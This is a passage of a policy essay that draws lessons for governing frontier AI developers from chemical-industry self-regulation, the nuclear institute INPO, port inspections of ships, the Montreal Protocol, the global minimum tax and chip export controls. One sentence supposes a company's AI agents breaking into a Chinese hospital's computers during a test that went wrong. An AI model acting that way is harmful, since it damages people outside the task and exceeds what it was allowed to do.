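An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies therefore had their own reasons to use what they learned about preventing accidents. If AI developers behave similarly, an industry programme would do more to stop thieves from copying model weights than to stop customers from using a model to hurt strangers.

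### What outside certification added

Responsible Care's checks were weak at first. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the campaign group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were able and willing to give the information.

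In 2002 the association decided to require independent certification. That year, an official responded to King and Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Certification became compulsory in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

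There was good reason to expect this to help. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies cover 1996 to 2010. They cannot rule out a small benefit, but they should have detected a large one.

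The most likely explanation is that the certifiers examined how a company managed its risks, not how much it polluted. A company could keep excellent records, train its staff and hold a yearly review, and still emit as much as before. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that members had already made the improvements that were in their own interest. The White House Accord's auditors could have the same problem as the certifiers, because they check whether a developer's controls work as the developer intended.

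### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a voluntary programme to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. Nearly 1,300 companies joined. They faced no penalty for missing the targets, but the public could look up their emissions. The EPA reported that the country reached the 50 percent target in 1994, a year early.

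Some of that reduction had nothing to do with the programme, because the EPA started counting three years before the programme began. The total also included cuts by companies that never joined. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already forcing manufacturers to phase them out. Congress's auditors questioned the EPA's claims as early as 1994.

Economists disagree about how much of the remaining reduction the programme caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon estimated in 1999 that joining cut chemical companies' releases of the target substances by about 28 percent between 1991 and 1993. But a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran, cited in Li and colleagues' survey of the evidence, found that participants in several key industries did no better than other companies once she weighted emissions by their effect on health. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined individual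 facilities and found little evidence that the programme reduced emissions.

A numerical target made it easy to see whether emissions had fallen. To tell whether companies had cut them because of the pledge, researchers also needed figures from before the programme and from companies outside it. Such figures existed for 33/50, but the 2023 White House commitments had neither kind.

### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

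Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every US company with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed many of the people involved for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), still the best-known account of how INPO works.

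INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, spends around two weeks watching people work, inspecting equipment and interviewing managers. It looks for good practice as well as rule violations, and returns later to check whether the plant has fixed its problems. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

The public does not see these ratings, but at a closed meeting each year, INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had scored. Rees describes the embarrassment of those at the bottom, who had to face people they had known for years. The others had reason to pressure them, because another serious accident could have led the government or the public to shut down the whole industry. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (Rees, quoted in Barnett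 and King 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

A bad rating also costs money. Most operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. If one plant has an expensive accident, the other operators help pay for it through their insurer, so they want a badly run plant to pay more or improve. But the premium is probably minor compared with the cost of a shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $1 million a day if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour.

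The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backs up INPO. This federal agency licenses reactors, can close them, and has its own inspectors at every plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO needed the NRC's power to get enough change at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. It had criticized the plant's management for years, but ratings and embarrassment alone had not been enough. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, where it had much more influence because the plant was closed and losing money. The company's two top executives left in 1988.

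### Did INPO make plants safer?

US reactors became far more reliable after 1979. They produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Emergency shutdowns, which strain equipment and can signal deeper problems, also became much rarer. Rees gives INPO much of the credit.

It is hard to say how much credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) deserves for safer reactors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also imposed many new safety requirements, and operators gained experience. Owners closed about a dozen reactors between 1989 and 1998, including some of the worst performers, which raised the industry's average. Researchers cannot compare members with non-members, because every operator joined at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this difficulty as one reason to study Responsible Care instead.

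Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a company can keep a reactor running when it ought to stop for repairs, as happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The owner had postponed an inspection, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, but a single earlier accident is too little data to estimate how many others to expect.

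The case for INPO therefore rests on Rees's detailed account of how it changed managers' behaviour, supported by trends that have several possible causes. The statistical evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is much stronger.

### What differed between the two industries

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | About a tenth of US chemical firms, mostly large ones | Every US nuclear operator | Six American companies in the White House Accord; more under European and state law |
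| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves; reviews by peers from 1996 | Regular visits by a common inspector | Auditors that each company chooses; embedded evaluators at some companies |
| Consequence of a poor result | Offers of help | Low rating in front of peers, higher premiums, possible referral to the NRC | Bad publicity, and in some cases fines or lawsuits |
| Strongest authority behind it | Ordinary environmental law | An agency that can close a plant | The European Commission can restrict sales in the EU; no US agency has a general power to stop a model |

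King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions, administered by outsiders who are well informed about what companies do. Han and colleagues find a similar result for pledges in their models. But INPO had inspection, sanctions, a strong regulator and a small membership, so it is unclear from its success which of these mattered most.

Responsible Care later added certification by outside inspectors, but it still had no emissions targets and no stronger regulator behind it, and researchers could not detect any benefit. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, good inspection and peer pressure were not enough, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to act. Both cases suggest that inspection needs to be backed by sanctions, although one programme and one plant are limited evidence for a general rule.

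The two industries also differed in how much one company's accident harmed the others. Barnett and King found that this harm grew among chemical companies after Bhopal, then fell once the industry created Responsible Care. The programme apparently protected the industry's reputation even though its members did not reduce pollution faster. This may have weakened their reason to police one another.

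Through the Price-Anderson Act, Congress required nuclear operators to help pay for one another's accidents. Each operator buys private liability insurance for its own plant. If an accident causes more damage than this insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. An operator with ten well-run reactors could therefore owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

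### Could AI developers create an INPO?

Several parts of INPO would be easy enough to copy. There are fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear operators, and their chief executives know one another. An institute could send inspectors to each company, rate its security and testing, and show all the executives every company's ratings once a year. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this inspection, but each company makes its own arrangements, so the companies are hard to compare.

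AI developers would find it much harder to copy INPO's use of employees from other utilities as inspectors. An electric utility in Georgia lost nothing when a visitor from Illinois learned how it trained its operators, because the two served different customers. But a Google employee inspecting OpenAI would learn things that could help Google compete with it. AI inspectors would therefore have to come from independent organizations, and even METR, which is independent, could not publish much of its best evidence from Anthropic.

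The oil industry faced a similar difficulty after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. A presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, but noted that oil companies, unlike nuclear operators, compete with one another and guard their technology. It also recommended a stronger government regulator and warned against letting the industry's lobbying association run the institute, but in 2011 the industry set up its safety centre inside that association.

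Secrecy is another problem. INPO keeps its ratings from the public so that plant staff will speak openly, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep INPO reports confidential. This is tolerable in nuclear power because the NRC has its own inspectors. In AI, California had to sue OpenAI to learn of its incidents, and the European Commission has learned of some cases from the press. If ratings of AI developers were confidential, the public would have to trust the industry unless a government could also inspect the companies.

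AI developers are less obviously hostages of each other. After the hacks of 2026, American and European authorities investigated several companies, including some that had not caused the worst accident. But a developer can gain when a rival has an accident. Suppose new rules after the accident cost a company $1 billion, but customers leaving the rival bring the company $2 billion. The company gains $1 billion overall, so it has little reason to help the rival improve. Nuclear operators with regional monopolies could not win each other's customers.

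Congress could create a stronger common interest with a shared insurance pool like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. If five developers each owed up to $2 billion for an accident at any of them, all five would want to know which was the most careless. The pool would also provide up to $10 billion, over thirty times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI had reportedly arranged for new AI risks. But Price-Anderson limits what operators pay in total, and Amodei opposes weakening AI companies' liability. Insurers would also need a way to tell safe developers from unsafe ones, as they can with nuclear plants by using INPO's ratings.

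Such a system can survive competition. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that sold power in those markets bought almost half of the country's reactors. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes, together with mergers, raised reactors' output by about 10 percent. Catherine Hausman reported in 2014 that safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and by some measures may have improved.

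Nuclear power companies were competing to run existing reactors for as many hours as possible. Many of the faults that make a reactor dangerous also force it to stop, so careful maintenance was usually profitable. None of these companies could capture the electricity market by finishing a more powerful reactor three months early, but an AI developer might win a lasting advantage by releasing a better model first. Extra testing delays that release. The nuclear evidence is therefore more relevant to competition to provide a reliable service than to a race to a new technology.

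Nuclear operators also could not escape the NRC by moving abroad. A company cannot move a reactor to another country or supply Pennsylvania with electricity from a plant in China, and closing a plant means losing an investment worth billions of dollars. An AI developer can train its next model abroad and sell it to Americans over the internet, and so can a foreign rival that never belonged to the institute. A regulator could close every unsafe reactor in the United States by controlling the sites, but with AI it would also have to control developers' access to American customers.

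## Rules for companies that can move: shipping, ozone-depleting chemicals and corporate tax

Unlike a nuclear operator, which cannot take its reactor abroad, a shipowner can change a ship's nationality with some paperwork, and a multinational company can shift its profits to another country without moving its factories. Governments have found ways to regulate both. They have also phased out a group of ozone-depleting chemicals that any country could have kept making.

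### Ports that inspect any ship

International law gives a ship the nationality of the country that registers it, its flag state, and makes that country responsible for the ship's safety. Some countries run "open registries", which register ships for foreign owners in return for fees, so an owner can choose a country with low taxes and light supervision. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to the newspaper To Vima. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

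Governments have agreed on common safety standards for ships through a UN agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), but they cannot make every flag state enforce them, so ports do some of the enforcement. After the tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, European governments agreed to share inspections of foreign ships. Their 1982 agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), now has 27 active members, including Canada. Inspectors hold every ship to the international standards, even if its flag state never accepted them. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults, and ports can ban ships that inspectors repeatedly detain.

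In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 60 percent of them, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A similar group of countries around the Pacific inspected about two thirds of visiting ships and detained ships 1,255 times, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. A detained ship earns nothing, so the owner starts losing money over a violation the same day, without a court ruling.

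The Paris group also puts pressure on the registries. It places each flag on a white, grey or black list according to how often inspectors detained its ships over three years. A low-risk ship under a white-list flag can go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship is inspected about every six months. Shipowners who use a registry with a bad record therefore lose more time to inspections.

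| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, so owners can still choose a foreign flag for tax reasons without choosing an unsafe one. The rates do not describe the average ship, because inspectors more often check ships they expect to be in poor condition.

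Some evidence suggests that inspection works. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 874 repeat inspections in Swedish records and found 63 percent fewer faults at the next inspection. Part of that fall might have happened anyway, since a ship inspected at its worst will often look better the next time. Franses and Knapp (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes*, used 183,819 inspections to look for an effect on accidents and could measure one only for very serious accidents.

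Some owners seem willing to tolerate repeated detention. In 2025 the Tokyo group listed 52 ships that inspectors had detained at least three times within twelve months. The Paris MoU warns that other substandard ships avoid inspection by passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. It also warns of a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates. The IMO is preparing guidelines on registration, partly to combat this fraud, but they will not be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

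### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A kilogram of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a national ban would achieve little if production moved abroad.

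The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required them to stop. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also stopped importing certain products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. A non-member could be exempt from these trade restrictions if it showed that it kept to the Protocol's limits.

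A chemical company that moved its factory to a non-member therefore lost its customers in every member country. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions made joining self-reinforcing. A country loses little by staying out while there are few members, but once its main trading partners have joined, it does better by joining too, as in the stag hunt.

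Poorer countries, which had used few CFCs, also objected that industrial countries were asking them to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that others had caused. The protocol gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to cover these countries' extra costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years and was to grow to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

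DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had opposed regulation for years. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits. In early March 1988 its chairman still told US senators that the science did not justify a drastic cut. Later that month, after a major scientific review found that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

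DuPont had commercial reasons to accept limits. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal. A treaty would create a market for them. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. It also expected the United States to restrict CFCs anyway, and a treaty would bind its European competitors as well. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe stress these motives in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects the popular story that DuPont already had a substitute ready when it changed its position.

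It also helped that CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and that a refrigerator using a substitute still kept food cold. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that has paused cannot offer a substitute to a customer who wants a more capable model. But a careful AI developer resembles DuPont in one respect. If customers will not pay for extra testing, the developer gains from a law that makes its rivals do the testing too.

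Governments also had a clearer interest in protecting the ozone layer than they now have in slowing AI. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost about $21 billion and bring Americans nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. On those figures, the United States stood to gain by acting whatever others did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has an estimate for AI that governments accept in the same way.

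Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced about half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Scientists cannot detect an AI training run this way. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its owner is using it to train a dangerous model or to serve customers.

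### Taxing profits that another country leaves untaxed

A country with a low corporate tax rate attracts profits that companies would otherwise report elsewhere. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year. Under the agreement, a country can keep a lower rate, but other countries can then collect the difference.

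Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 percent. It pays €5 million there, €10 million less than the 15 percent minimum. RSM, an accounting network, describes the order in which countries may claim the missing amount. The low-tax country comes first and can collect the €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can. If the home country has not adopted the rules either, other countries where the group operates can divide the amount according to the group's employees and physical assets in each.

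The table shows who collects what, in millions of euros. It leaves out the allowances for payroll and equipment.

| Situation | Low-tax country | Germany | Other countries | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the minimum tax | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Low-tax country adds a top-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Low-tax country adds none, Germany collects | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither collects the top-up | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

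The group pays €15 million in each of the last three cases. If the low-tax country leaves €10 million of that for other countries to collect, the low-tax country loses that revenue and the group saves nothing. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinational groups in 2025.

The system depended on countries being able to tax foreign groups, and the United States objected. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the 2021 agreement had no force there. Congress then drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped the plan in June, after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt US-based groups from the second and third steps. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the wider group of countries put the exemption into effect in January 2026 on the grounds that US law already taxes domestic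 and foreign profits robustly enough.

RSM reports that all 147 members of that group accepted the new "side-by-side" arrangement, and that only the United States qualified for it at the time. US multinationals still owe any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they earn their profits. They also remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025, according to Grant Thornton, another accounting network.

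If the group in the example were American, the low-tax country could again attract it by dropping its top-up. The group would pay €5 million there, and neither Germany nor any other country could use the minimum-tax rules to collect the other €10 million. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it averages taxes across countries, so a group that pays a lot of tax in Germany may owe the United States nothing more on its lightly taxed profits elsewhere.

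A safety rule could work in much the same way. Suppose an AI developer saves $100 million a year by moving to a country that requires no outside testing. If the countries where it sells its models require the same tests at the company's expense, it saves nothing by moving. The new host country then has a reason to do the testing itself, because it would learn more about the company and could collect the fees. But most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could demand another exemption. If other governments accepted the voluntary White House Accord as equivalent to their own rules, American companies would avoid rules that still applied to everyone else.

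### What an AI developer can move

The model is the easiest thing for an AI company to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a company could copy to another continent in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Theft is such a concern partly because models are so easy to copy.

Moving a company's legal seat takes longer and may achieve less. If the shareholders of an American company own at least 80 percent of the foreign company that replaces it, US tax law generally still treats the new company as American. A company that moves also remains subject to rules that apply where it sells, such as the EU's AI Act.

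Researchers can work abroad, and the leading companies already have offices in several countries. But a company cannot order hundreds of specialists to emigrate without losing some of them to rivals that stay. The move would also interrupt some of its work, and the interruption could harm the company more than the safety rule it wanted to escape.

A developer can rent computing power abroad fairly quickly if someone has already built the data centre. Building its own takes longer because it needs land, electricity and chips. American companies were planning to build abroad well before the arguments of 2026. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced plans for a one-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

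On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and that any that tried would face penalties (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He was urging American communities to accept data centres and charge for them, after voters of both parties showed their opposition in the midterm elections. A ban would make it harder for developers to escape an American safety law, although safety was not his reason. If the ban covered only construction, a developer could still rent servers from a foreign owner.

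Customers are the hardest thing for a developer to replace. It can leave California and keep selling to Californians, as the state's legislators understood when companies warned of an exodus. But if it stops selling in the United States or Europe, it loses revenue that pays for its next model, and its competitors can win those customers and spend the revenue on their own models.

Capital is easier to replace. Any company that sells shares in the United States, as Anthropic has, comes under American securities law, even if the company is foreign. But there are large investors elsewhere. SoftBank, a Japanese company, led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, and funds from the Gulf states have invested in several developers. A government could raise the cost of capital for a developer that left, but probably could not cut off its funding altogether.

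Advanced chips are harder to obtain from another source. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips developers use for training. TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan, and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A developer that moved to a country without access to these chips could keep its model files and most of its staff but still fall behind within months.

Controlling access to customers and chips is therefore governments' best chance of enforcing rules on AI companies as ports do on ships. A government can keep an untested model out of its market, as a port can refuse a ship. But ship inspectors work to agreed standards. They can check whether a fire door meets the rule, and a ship that fails in Rotterdam would probably fail in Hamburg. AI evaluators have no such common standard, so the same model might pass in one country and fail in another.

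Governments can't enforce shipping rules in port on ships that never call there. Similarly, controlling market access gives them little power over downloaded copies of a model, or over a developer that earns no money in their territory.

### Chips as a lever on foreign rivals

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The restrictions also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology. They reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, so a Chinese company has less to gain by rushing while American companies hold back.

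Having fewer chips slows a developer down without stopping it. A training run that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would take 290 days on 10,000. The developer can still finish, especially if its engineers find methods that use less computing power.

In late 2026 China could buy chips no more advanced than Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind. Trump saw a drawback in a complete ban, saying the Chinese would then "make them themselves."

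Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to overseas data centres that rent chips to them. Rentals are harder to police than shipments, because the chips can stay in Malaysia, for example, while a customer in Shanghai logs in, perhaps through a subsidiary with another name. The data centre's owner has to find out who the customer really is.

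China can retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that the electronics industry needs, but the suspension was due to expire at the end of November. Each further restriction on chips therefore puts some American supplies at risk.

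Unlike the Montreal Protocol, chip controls also don't reward good behavior. A country outside the protocol could restore its trade by joining or by keeping to the limits, but a Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly and pauses when they fail gets no more chips than one that does neither. The controls may give careful American companies more time, but they give Chinese companies no reason to be careful. A conditional version would offer chips in return for inspection and let the seller cut off supplies if the buyer broke the terms, but it would require the United States to help a rival it is trying to keep behind.

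### What a four-month lead is worth

Controls on chips and companies do even less about models that are already public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards. A capability that OpenAI or Anthropic releases with safeguards in January may therefore be available without safeguards in May.

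Suppose a law delays the closed companies' next release by 90 days, while open developers, many of them Chinese, keep to their own schedule. Open models' lag behind closed ones would shrink from about 120 days to 30. After a second 90-day delay, open models would be about 60 days ahead. On these assumptions, rules for a few closed companies can delay a new model by only about four months before someone else releases an equivalent.

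The assumption that open developers would keep their pace is probably too pessimistic. Some of them train on closed models' answers, and all of them learn from what the leading developers publish. If the leaders release later, the followers have less to copy and may slow down too. A rule for the leaders can therefore delay everyone, and the delay can be longer if the followers depend on them more.

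The lag between public releases can also understate the leaders' advantage. Anthropic held back Mythos for roughly as long as the lag Epoch estimated. A company that keeps a model to itself for four months may be about eight months ahead of open developers when it starts using the model. Delaying release can therefore be useful if outsiders spend the time preparing, for example by fixing software flaws the new model has found.

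The four-month lag is also an average based on general ability. An open model may lag by more in biology and by less in programming. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for a particular danger needs to measure the lag in the relevant skill separately.

A market-access rule could require developers of open models to test them before release, and could apply to the cloud companies that host those models. A developer that sells nothing in the country could still ignore the rule, so its home government would need to act as well.

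### Attempts to bind governments

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed at a summit in Washington to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The two official accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" where China refers to AI. Neither account mentions limits on what companies may develop.

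Trump had ruled out limits beforehand, writing that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi Jinping called for both countries to keep AI under human control.

An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test that went wrong, China might take it for an attack by the US government. But a government can only report incidents it knows about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic systems that require the main companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The United States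 has no federal requirement for companies to report such incidents.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. This would help both countries even if neither trusted the other, because a better test is useful even when a rival has it too. The exchange would also reveal something about what each country's models can do, which may limit how much they share.

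Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. This goes further than what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers how armies use AI but not how companies develop it.

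The following day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier opposition to new restrictions. WGCU notes that he did not say what the guardrails would require, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In his view, China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A country that expects to take the lead soon has less reason to accept limits, while a leader that expects to be overtaken may want to use its advantage while it lasts.

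Britain's prime minister has called for a global pact, and the European Commission also wants one. A pact on the Montreal model would need limits that outsiders can check, a trade penalty for countries that stay out, and a reward for those that join. Access to advanced chips could serve as both penalty and reward if the countries that supply them were willing to sell to any country that accepted inspection. But in November Trump said he wanted China to have only older chips and would be content if it got none.
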